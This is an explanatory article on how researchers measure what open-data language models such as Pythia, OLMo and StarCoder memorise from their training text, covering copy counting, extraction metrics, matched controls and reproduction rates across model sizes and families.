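# What Pythia and other open language models remember of their training data, and how well they recall rare text

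## What are Pythia and the other open model families, and why can their memory be checked?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. It can sometimes reproduce passages of that writing word for word, or answer questions using facts from it. How much a model remembers matters for copyright and privacy, and also for test scores, because a model that has memorised the answers to an exam looks more capable than it is. A model's memory is hard to measure because most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a passage is a copy or how often the original appeared in training.

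A few groups have published their language models along with the training text. The best known example is Pythia, a set of 16 models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, are newer and larger.

### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. This loss is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and zero only when *p* is 1. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce the average loss. Whatever the model retains of the text is spread across its parameters rather than stored as a separate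 copy, so the practical test is to supply part of a passage and see what the model predicts next.

In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained the first OLMo models. They put an end marker after every document, joined the documents into one stream and cut it into pieces of 2,048 tokens. They then shuffled the pieces and fed them to the model in batches of about 4 million tokens, adjusting the weights once per batch. One pass through the whole corpus is called an epoch. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

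Many developers now follow pretraining with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected material. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat assistant or a reasoning model.

Many companies let anyone download the weights of their models, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such weights are only the last product of a long process and cannot support many kinds of research. Someone studying memory with only the weights can prompt the model and measure its probabilities, but cannot confirm that a sentence was in the training text, count its copies, or find a similar sentence that was certainly absent to use as a control. An open-data model is one whose weights and training text are both public, while a closed-data model is one whose training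 text is undisclosed, even if its weights are free to download.

### Pythia and the Pile

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia models for research on training, and gave up some performance to keep them comparable. The suite has eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on a corpus called the Pile and once on a deduplicated version of it.

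The Pile is a public collection of English-language datasets that several earlier models had also used. It contains 334 billion tokens when counted with Pythia's tokeniser. The team deduplicated it with MinHash, a technique that estimates how much two documents overlap, and removed near-copies above a similarity threshold of 0.87. That left 207 billion tokens. MinHash compares whole documents, so a paragraph quoted on a hundred otherwise different web pages can still appear a hundred times in the deduplicated data.

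All 16 models trained on 299,892,736,000 tokens, split into 143,000 batches. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training began, ten at doubling intervals from batch 1 to batch 512, and then one every 1,000 batches.

The order of the data is also public, and it is the same for every model size. A script in the release rebuilds the exact contents of each batch. If a passage fell in batch 60,500, a researcher can compare the checkpoints from batches 60,000 and 61,000, then repeat the comparison at other sizes. Earlier studies of memorisation could not do this properly because they relied on GPT-Neo, an older EleutherAI family. Biderman and colleagues point out that the GPT-Neo models had slightly different training data in different orders, and inconsistent checkpoints.

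### OLMo, OpenLLaMA and StarCoder

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) ran the same memory tests on Pythia and five other model families. The table shows what each family offers (M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion).

| Family | Parameters | Pretraining corpus | Size of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | the Pile, standard or deduplicated | 334B or 207B tokens |
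| OLMo 1 | 1B, 7B | a sample of Dolma | 2T tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | OLMo 2 Mix 1124 | 3.9T tokens |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93T tokens |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B, 7B, 13B | RedPajama | about 1.4T tokens |
| StarCoder | 1B, 3B, 7B, 15.5B | part of The Stack | over 800 GB of code |

The OLMo corpora are mostly web pages. Web pages supply about 2.2 trillion of Dolma's 2.7 trillion tokens, and the rest is code, Reddit posts, academic papers, books and Wikipedia. The OLMo 3 mix adds a large collection of academic PDFs, which makes up nearly 14% of the total (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). OpenLLaMA is an independent reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA model.

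Unlike the other families, StarCoder was trained on computer code, which came from public GitHub repositories in 86 programming languages. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) puts the corpus at 305 million files. According to *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023), the smaller versions of StarCoder's base model used exactly the same data as the largest, so StarCoder, like Pythia, lets researchers compare model sizes while keeping the data the same. Another family, Hubble, differs from all of these because its makers planted chosen texts in the corpus a set number of times.

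### Counting copies

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) avoid this by sorting the corpus in advance. Their index, also called infini-gram, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there.

The string "aabaca" has six suffixes, one starting at each position. In alphabetical order they are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The suffixes that begin with "a" form one block, and its length, four, is the number of times "a" occurs. The same holds for any search string, so the computer only has to find where the block starts and ends, and the work grows with the logarithm of the corpus size. On RedPajama, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the public query service, gives the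 example of "University of Washington", which occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama.

The index counts only exact matches, so the true number of copies may be higher. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used the index to count sentences from six classic novels and found the main reasons for undercounting. A reprint with a curly quotation mark, different punctuation or a line break in another place is a different string of tokens, so the index does not count it. The undercount grows with length. Nik Khah took twelve spans from the middle of the novels and extended each from 6 to 40 words. Most kept their counts, but a minority fell by a factor of about ten past 25 words, and one had reached zero by 10 words. A paragraph of 140 words typically returned zero, although the books were certainly in the corpus, so the study used only sentences of 10 to 16 words.

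Searches can also miss copies because of tokenisation. Infini-gram searches tokens rather than letters, so it finds only matches that line up with token boundaries. In its standard indexes, the query "University of Washington" starts with a token that includes the preceding space. The same phrase right after an opening bracket starts with a different token and isn't counted. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by indexing raw bytes, and its index covers the Pile's training text. It is slower than Infini-gram, taking up to 25 seconds for a very long query on a large corpus, and it still misses a reprint with changed punctuation.

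Other copies are not in the index. The index of OLMo 2's pretraining mix leaves out mid-training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller index that adds mid-training and post-training data but omits any mid-training source already in the pretraining mix. Wikipedia is one such source, so a Wikipedia passage that appeared in both stages is counted only once.

A search may return nothing because the server is down or the query is badly formed, which is easy to mistake for a true count of zero. To catch these failures, Nik Khah began every batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and discarded the batch if that line had a count of zero. Even a true zero rules out only that exact string, so a close variant may still be in the corpus.

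Counts from one corpus also do not apply to another. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* had about a hundred copies in OLMo 2's pretraining mix and about ten in the Pile, while a sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories had five copies in OLMo 2's mix and fourteen in the Pile.

### From copies to exposures

A text's exposures, the number of times it came up in training, equal the number of copies in the corpus multiplied by the number of passes over the corpus. For Pythia, the difference between copies and exposures is large enough to matter.

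The deduplicated models trained on 299.9 billion tokens from a corpus of 207 billion, which is 1.45 passes. The first pass ended at around batch 99,000, and the models then began repeating the corpus. By the end of training, the models had trained twice on a passage with one copy in the deduplicated Pile if it fell in the repeated part, which covers about 45% of the corpus, and once otherwise. A study that reports such a passage as "seen once" may be wrong by a factor of two. Researchers can avoid this error by looking the passage up in the rebuilt batches, or by using only checkpoints from before the second pass began.

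For the standard models, an exact-match count in the Pile can instead overstate exposure, although Nik Khah writes that it never does. The full Pile is longer than the training run, so the models were not trained on roughly a tenth of it, and a passage with a single copy has about a one-in-ten chance of having been left out. The error is small for the sentences in Khah's study, most of which had more than a few copies, but it could decide the result for text with a single copy. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues urge anyone who studies the effect of training data to count from the released data loader.

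A passage that occurs exactly once in both versions of the Pile appeared in training an average of 0.9 times for the standard models and 1.45 times for the deduplicated ones. Deduplication reduced the repetition of common text, but because the team kept the length of training the same, it increased exposure to rare text by about 60%.

The number of passes over the training data can also be calculated for the OLMo models. The 7B model of OLMo 1 trained for 2.46 trillion tokens on a 2-trillion-token sample, so it got about a quarter of the way through a second pass. OLMo 2's pretraining covered the mix once at 7B, about 1.3 times at 13B and 1.55 times at 32B. For mid-training, Walsh and colleagues ran the stage several times from the same starting point, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights, so the final model has no single history of exposures for that stage.

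The number of passes StarCoder made over its training data has to be estimated. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that the base model was trained on one trillion tokens in total. Code in Dolma averages about three bytes per token. At that rate, StarCoder's 800 GB corpus holds about 260 billion tokens, and training would have covered it nearly four times. A file that appears once in the corpus would therefore have been used in training about four times.

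In OLMo 3, the repetition is in the corpus itself. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact duplicates, near-duplicates and repeated long strings, which cut their web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. They then deliberately added repetition back, repeating the web pages their classifier rated best up to seven times. A set of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens in the cleaned pool to 152 billion in the training mix, an average of about 4.5 copies each. Both the pool and the mix are public, but counting copies in the pool will give the wrong number. Chen and colleagues note that infini-gram offers no query service for OLMo 3, so for now counting requires searching the released files.

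A further, minor correction is needed because developers cut the text stream into pieces of 2,048 tokens. The model never processes a passage whole if a cut falls inside it, which happens about 3% of the time for a passage of 64 tokens.

### What these families cannot represent

All of these models are smaller and older than today's leading ones. The largest in the table has 32 billion parameters. The comparison by Chen and colleagues leaves out open-data models with 70 billion, such as Apertus and K2-V2. Much of the evidence on memory comes from Pythia, which was trained on about a twentieth as many tokens as OLMo 3. Pythia also quickly became outdated as a guide to what models can do. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32B chat version of OLMo 2 scored 49%, and the 32B reasoning version of OLMo 3.1 scored 96%, level with Qwen 3 at the same size. Scale, data and training method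 all changed between Pythia and these newer models, so a figure measured on Pythia may not hold for them.

Most of the results also concern base models. These are convenient to test because a base model given the start of a passage will try to continue it, while a chat model may summarise the passage, comment on it or decline. But the tests therefore measure what a direct prompt can draw from the weights, which may differ from what a user of a chat product would get. Researchers could compare the two using the OLMo releases, which include the chat models and the post-training data. The text is overwhelmingly English prose and computer code. Pythia's makers deliberately chose an English corpus, and Ettinger and colleagues filtered other languages out of their web pages. These families therefore offer little evidence about how well models remember text in any other language.

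## When does reproducing a text show that a model has memorised it?

A researcher who has the training text can give a model the start of a passage and check whether the model produces the rest. An exact match suggests that the model has memorised the passage, but a model can also produce a match by continuing a familiar pattern or a stock phrase. Any measure of memorisation therefore depends on how close a match the researcher requires and how they separate memorisation from good prediction.

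### Exact matches

The simplest test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the suffix. The model uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same output each time. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) calls a training string k-extractable if the model reproduces it exactly from the k tokens before it. Suppose the training data contains "Their email address is me@alice.com". If the model continues "Their email address" with "is me@alice.com", that continuation is 3-extractable, counting each word as a token.

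The researchers applied this test to Pythia. Running text through a model takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so they tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, about 3% of the text. They used the first 32 tokens as the prefix and the next 32 as the suffix.

They also gave each sequence a memorisation score, which is the share of the 32 suffix positions where the model's token matches the original. A sequence with a score of 1 is 32-extractable. In one of the paper's invented examples, the prompt is "The patient name is" and the ten-token suffix is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." The model produces "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, counting the full stop, so the score is 0.7, even though the first name, the pronoun and the country are wrong.

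In another example, the original is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model produces "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Only the first three tokens match. The words "on trial for tax" appear in both, but one position later in the model's version, so they don't count and the score is 0.3.

Requiring all 32 tokens to match hides partial learning, because a sequence with 31 correct tokens fails just as one with none does. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed individual tokens through Pythia's training and found that much of the memorisation happens before batch 20,000 of 143,000, while the count of 32-extractable sequences rises later.

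### Generation probability

Most applications do not use greedy decoding. They sample each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many outputs. The generation probability of a suffix is the chance that a single attempt produces it:

P(suffix given prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

T is the number of tokens in the suffix, and each p is the probability of the correct token given the prefix and the correct suffix tokens before it. A researcher can calculate these probabilities by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text.

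The probability of generating a suffix is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If every token has probability 0.99, the probability of generating a 50-token suffix is about 0.61. At 0.9 per token it is about 0.005, and at 0.5 it is about 10⁻¹⁵. Greedy decoding does not show these differences. In the 0.9 case it would reproduce the suffix every time, while random sampling would do so about once in 194 attempts.

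Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling would often produce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed measuring memorisation by the probability that the model generates the text. Studies of probabilistic extraction often use top-k sampling with k set to 40, which draws each token from the 40 most probable and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A suffix has probability zero if any of its tokens is not among the 40 most probable at its position.

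*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given one prefix from the novel, Meta's Llama 1 13B has a probability of 0.1431 of producing the exact suffix, or about one attempt in seven. Greedy decoding produces slightly different wording, so the model fails the greedy test.

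### Small differences in wording

That example also shows why exact matching undercounts memorisation. Two other continuations, with probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, differ only slightly from Fitzgerald's text. Adding these to the probability of the exact passage gives a chance of at least 0.3579 that the model produces the passage or something very close to it.

Researchers have measured how close a continuation is to the original text in several ways. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They counted a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75. They found up to twice as many memorised examples this way as with exact matching. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples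 and warned that it could count too many cases as well as too few.

Cooper and Lemley's team instead used edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. This handles shifted text better than the memorisation score. The two versions of the Billy Bob sentence differ at seven of ten positions, but four edits turn one into the other. The near-verbatim probability of a suffix is the total probability of every continuation within a chosen edit distance of it, often five tokens for a 50-token suffix.

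Nobody can add up that total directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to substitute at most two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Reliably estimating a probability near 0.001 by sampling takes around 100,000 attempts per passage. The team instead used a form of beam search. At each step, it extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the best 20 results. At the last step it keeps all the extensions, up to 800 complete continuations with known probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of those within the edit distance gives a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability, using about as much computation as 20 sampling attempts.

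OLMo 2 32B had a probability of at least 0.001 of producing the exact suffix for 1.42% of Wikipedia passages, and a near-verbatim suffix for 2.57%. Across the models tested, there were some passages where the exact suffix had no chance of appearing but close variants had a combined probability above 0.85.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

All of these measures show how readily a model produces a passage, but not why. The main objection to treating them as measures of memory is that models also complete text that was absent from training.

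A model can reproduce a text simply because the prompt contains it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training cutoff. Someone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken this copying for a 70% memorisation rate.

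One published test for memorisation can count text that the model never saw in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a text is memorised if a computer search can find a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. Cooper and Swanberg's team tried this on Llama 2 13B. They changed the success criterion because the released code often recorded a success when the model failed to produce the text in actual generation. They found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token hockey quotation "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of its words.

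A model can also complete a text by continuing a pattern, such as a list of numbers or a repeated "I love you", whether or not that exact text was in its training data.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by removing text and retraining. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The team deleted these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

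The result depended heavily on what the team deleted. In the 40% case, they removed only exact copies of the 50-token passages. In the strictest version, they removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage on the list, about 31% of the training data in total. The retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages.

Much of the text that the model could still complete after exact copies were removed from its training data was template text. One passage came from a genealogy site that repeats the same sentences about family history on each surname's page. Deleting one surname's page leaves the others, so the model only has to insert the right name. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran the same 25-token test on an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and found that many of the completed documents were software licences and other boilerplate, which also exist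 in many slightly different versions. In the experiment by Liu and Choquette-Choo's team, the completions that remained after the strictest filter were mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

The team searched the training data for text close to a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. They found no case of what they call creative generalisation, in which a model produces a passage that neither a neighbouring text nor a recognisable pattern explains. But the search took a lot of resources and covered only a few passages, so the share of the 40% that near-copies explain is unknown.

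They also showed that someone could exploit the gap. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters, briefly trained further on the altered versions, reproduced its target text word for word. A search for exact runs of tokens, such as an infini-gram query, could find nothing, although the versions together contained the whole text. When they instead broke the text into separate 25-token chunks, the models mostly failed to put it back together.

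### Comparing with matched controls

Cooper and Swanberg's team accept that models can complete text they weren't trained on, and propose measuring how often this happens. Their method compares each passage with matched controls, which are similar texts known to be absent from training.

The researcher first chooses controls in the same way as the test passages, matching their kind of source, format and length. The training data must contain no copy or near-copy of a control, meaning nothing within a chosen edit distance of it. The researcher then scores every test passage and control, usually by generation probability, using the same model, type of prompt and decoding method.

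The next step is to calculate a conformal p-value for each passage. With N controls, it is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

With 19 controls, a passage that ranks above all of them has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. If two controls rank equal to or above it, the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. If the passage were absent from the training data, like the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first by chance one time in 20. Because the calculation uses only ranks, this holds for any distribution of scores, provided the controls are comparable to the passage.

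The researcher also chooses an acceptable false-positive rate in advance, which sets the threshold. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, 0.001 × 5,001 = 5.001, which rounds down to 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. A passage that scores strictly above it has a p-value of at most 5/5,001, just under 0.1%, and counts as memorised. The lowest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls can support is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, which requires a passage to score higher than every control.

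With the "repeat after me" prompt, the controls score as high as the training passages. This raises the threshold, so the test gives no grounds for claiming that the model has memorised the passages. The same happens with number patterns and with prompts that leak the answer, so the researcher does not need a separate rule for each case.

If a passage is above the threshold, we can conclude only that the training data contained it or a close variant, and that the model gives it more probability than general predictability explains. If a passage is below the threshold, we cannot conclude anything, because the model may have memorised it in a way that this prompt does not bring out. We also cannot draw a conclusion from a passage that was in the training data but is easy to predict, such as a list of Roman numerals.

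The certified false-positive rate of 0.1% is an average over all the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a threshold at the fifth-highest score, the true rate is above 0.1% for 44% of possible sets and below about 0.18% for 95% of possible sets. The guarantee applies to each passage separately, so someone who tested 5,000 passages that were all absent from training should expect about five false alarms.

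Cooper and Swanberg's team use this framework to respond to the retraining experiment. They point out that Liu and Choquette-Choo's team did not remove near-duplicates of training text from the passages they treated as absent. If a close variant stayed in the data, the model may have completed the passage from memory of that variant, so the completion is not a counterexample. They add that the failure of one test is not evidence against another test that has proper controls.

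The reply is convincing for template pages and famous quotations, but it is partly a matter of definition, because it depends on how large an edit distance still counts as the same text. The two papers, which share an author in Percy Liang of Stanford, also agree more than the reply suggests. Liu and Choquette-Choo's team report a large overlap between text that models complete and text in the training data, and they mainly criticise defining "in the training data" by exact runs of tokens. Both papers support treating a completed passage as good evidence that the model trained on that text or something close to it, if the passage is long and hard to predict.

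The test's accuracy depends on its controls. If some controls were in the training data, for instance because a new article quotes an old one, they score high and raise the threshold, so the test misses real cases of memorisation. If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold is too low and the test produces more false positives than the stated rate. Sometimes no good control exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a researcher would have to use other mystery fiction and say so.

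### The test on OLMo 2 and Wikipedia

Cooper and Swanberg's team tried the method on OLMo 2. They drew 5,000 training passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the 32B base model a 50-token prefix from each passage and compared suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

| Result for OLMo 2 32B | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
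|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability a passage must exceed, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Share of training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that can be certified from the controls, which is slightly above the share of controls the model reproduced. For 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of training passages, and the floor is about 24% of that rate. A study without controls would have counted all 7.54% as memorised. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from a single matching control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so even the floor of 0.04% is too high.

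The controls become much harder to complete as the suffix grows. With a one-token suffix, the model correctly completed 65% of training passages and 58% of controls. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%. The 32-token suffix in the Pythia studies falls between the two lengths in the table, so predictable text should inflate those counts less than it does at 10 tokens. Measuring the exact amount for Pythia would require separate controls.

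When memorisation is measured by generation probability instead of greedy decoding, longer suffixes reveal more of it, even though the model reproduces them less often. Many 10-token controls are so predictable that a training passage stands out only if the model is almost certain to generate it. Almost all 50-token controls have negligible probability, so a training passage stands out even at a probability of one in 100,000. The resulting share of passages identified as memorised, 2.64%, is more than three times the share that greedy decoding found.

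Even that figure is probably lower than what this test could detect. A manual check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, and ten of those were among the highest scorers. Removing all 12 made the largest difference at the strictest false-positive rate, 0.02%, where the memorised share rose from 0.44% to 3.06%. The team then used the cleaned controls to compare model sizes, this time sampling from the whole vocabulary. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the memorised share was 2.74% for the 7B model, 3.68% for 13B and 3.70% for 32B.

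The training data contains more about people and events of 2021 to 2023 than about those of 2024, which could make the older passages easier to predict even without any memory of their wording. This difference between the groups is hard to remove, and it matters most for short suffixes, where one name or date can decide the result. The figures also do not apply to text that occurred only once in training, because OLMo 2's pretraining and mid-training both included Wikipedia.

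### Memorised and extractable

A generation probability of 0.0000089 can be strong evidence of memory and still mean that users will hardly ever meet the text. The chance that a suffix with generation probability p appears at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one attempt produces a passage with probability p, all n attempts miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Hayes and Swanberg's team used this in their original definition, in which a passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with probability at least p. There, p is the required chance of success across all n attempts rather than the probability for one attempt.

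The *Great Gatsby* passage has a generation probability of 0.1431, so 20 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the exact text. A Wikipedia passage at the 50-token threshold would need about 336,000 attempts for the same chance, and 100,000 attempts would give only 59%. For books, Cooper and colleagues found thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so the number of attempts needed can exceed what any computer could carry out.

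They therefore separate two terms that earlier work often treated as one. A passage is memorised if its generation probability is too high for predictability to explain, which a matched comparison can establish. It is extractable if it is memorised and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. For example, they use 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance, which requires a generation probability of at least 0.00003. The limit on attempts depends on how much computation is considered realistic, and on the search method. Beam search, with about as much computation as 20 attempts, can find some passages that random sampling would be unlikely to produce in 100,000.

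A k-extractable passage easily meets the requirement on attempts, because greedy decoding produces it the first time. But the definition of k-extractable doesn't require a comparison with controls, so a count of such passages can include licences, number sequences and other text that the model could have predicted anyway.

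## How much text do open models reproduce, and which text?

The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, can continue 1.62% of its training sequences word for word when given the first 32 tokens and tested on the next 32. Biderman and colleagues tested the openings of all 146 million sequences, so this comes to about 2.4 million passages. They did not run the same test on similar text the model had not seen, so it may have predicted some of these passages without memorizing them.

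### Reproduction rates by model size

The study gives a rate only for the 12B model, but the others can be calculated from how much the models' results overlap. For example, the 12B model reproduced 95.6% of the sequences that the 70M model did, and these shared sequences were 19.7% of the 12B model's total. The 70M model's total is therefore 0.197 ÷ 0.956 = 20.6% of the 12B model's, or 0.33% of all sequences.

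| Pythia model | Share of sequences reproduced | Of these, share that the 12B model also reproduced | Overlap as a share of the 12B model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.33% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 160M | 0.49% | 94.8% | 28.9% |
| 410M | 0.69% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1B | 0.89% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 1.4B | 0.97% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 2.8B | 1.17% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9B | 1.46% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B | 1.62% | n/a | n/a |

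The 12B model has about 170 times as many parameters as the 70M model and reproduces about five times as many sequences. A tenfold increase in size raises the share of sequences reproduced by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile reproduce slightly less, and Biderman and colleagues suggest that the extra half pass over the data may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication.

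Memorised passages typically continue well beyond the 32 tokens tested. The memorisation scores have a sharp peak at a perfect match, whereas long runs of correct tokens would be exponentially rarer than short ones if a model got each token right with a fixed probability. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) found a similar pattern in the deduplicated Pythia models, where extending the suffix from 32 to 48 tokens removed many matches but extending it from 64 to 96 removed relatively few.

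### Differences between families

The 2026 comparison, by the same three researchers, covers 20 models in six families. Chen and colleagues drew 300,000 sequences from each domain of each family's corpus, where a domain is a source such as GitHub or Wikipedia, or a single programming language. They then ran the same 32-token test as in the Pythia study.

In every family, larger models reproduced more text. Each doubling of size multiplied the rate by roughly the same factor. OLMo 2 reproduced 39,219 sequences at 1B parameters, 60,509 at 7B and 96,284 at 32B. Pythia fits this pattern less well, because its count rose by 43% between 410M and 1B but by only 1% between 6.9B and 12B.

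The differences between families are much larger, up to a factor of 100. StarCoder has the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and OLMo 1 has the lowest. Much of this gap comes from the choice of text, because StarCoder's sample is all code while most of OLMo 1's is prose. The counts for each domain allow a fairer comparison. If every domain supplied its full 300,000 sequences, the models with about 7 billion parameters reproduced these shares of code:

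| Model | Code sampled | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 7B | 21 programming languages | 8.3% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | GitHub | 5.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | StarCoder's corpus | 4.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | GitHub | 2.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 15 sets of educational code | 1.8% |
| OLMo 1 7B | StarCoder's corpus | 1.3% |

On code alone, StarCoder's reproduction rate is about six times OLMo 1's. Repetition raises recall, and StarCoder made roughly four passes over its corpus, which may explain some of the gap. Rates also vary between programming languages. StarCoder 7B reproduced about 25% of the Scala sequences and 7% of the Python ones.

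OLMo 3 has a lower rate than OLMo 2 at both 7B and 32B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger corpus, but they did not test the explanation. They also give corpus size as one reason for OLMo 1's low rate. But OLMo 2 has a rate several times higher than OLMo 1's, even though its corpus is about twice as large, so corpus size alone cannot explain the differences.

The samples may explain part of the difference between OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. OLMo 2's sample included mid-training data such as FLAN, a collection of exercises written to fixed templates. FLAN supplied a quarter of the sequences that the 7B model reproduced. On the same assumption about sample sizes, the 7B models' overall rates are about 1.4% for OLMo 2 and 1.1% for OLMo 3. Without FLAN, OLMo 2's rate falls to about 1.2%.

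On web pages, OLMo 3 7B has a higher rate (1.0%) than OLMo 2 has on either of its two sets of pages (0.5% and 0.8%). This may be because OLMo 3's makers repeated the best pages up to seven times. At 32B, OLMo 3's rate of 1.6% falls between OLMo 2's 1.2% and 3.0%.

The counts are also inconsistent with the earlier overall rate of 1.62% for Pythia. They imply that Pythia 12B reproduced 2.8% of the GitHub sequences, 0.5% of those from the Pile's general web pages and 0.01% of those from Wikipedia. GitHub makes up less than a tenth of the Pile, so these figures suggest a much lower overall rate. Different sampling methods may explain the gap. Biderman and colleagues tested every sequence in the training stream, where one long file of repetitive data fills many sequences. Chen and colleagues sampled each domain separately and left out five parts of the Pile for copyright reasons.

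### Code, boilerplate and prose

Chen and colleagues sorted the domains into three groups. Structured text, such as code and mathematics, follows a strict grammar. Semi-structured text, such as legal documents, has a set style, and free text is ordinary prose. The table shows how each model's reproduced sequences divide among these groups. It leaves out StarCoder, which trained only on code.

| Model | Structured | Semi-structured | Free text |
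|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 75.1% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| Pythia 12B | 74.3% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| OLMo 1 1B | 57.1% | 32.3% | 10.6% |
| OLMo 1 7B | 49.7% | 34.6% | 15.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44.7% | 9.7% | 45.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 39.8% | 12.1% | 48.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.0% | 6.4% | 44.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 44.4% | 7.9% | 47.7% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65.9% | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 58.7% | 13.2% | 28.1% |

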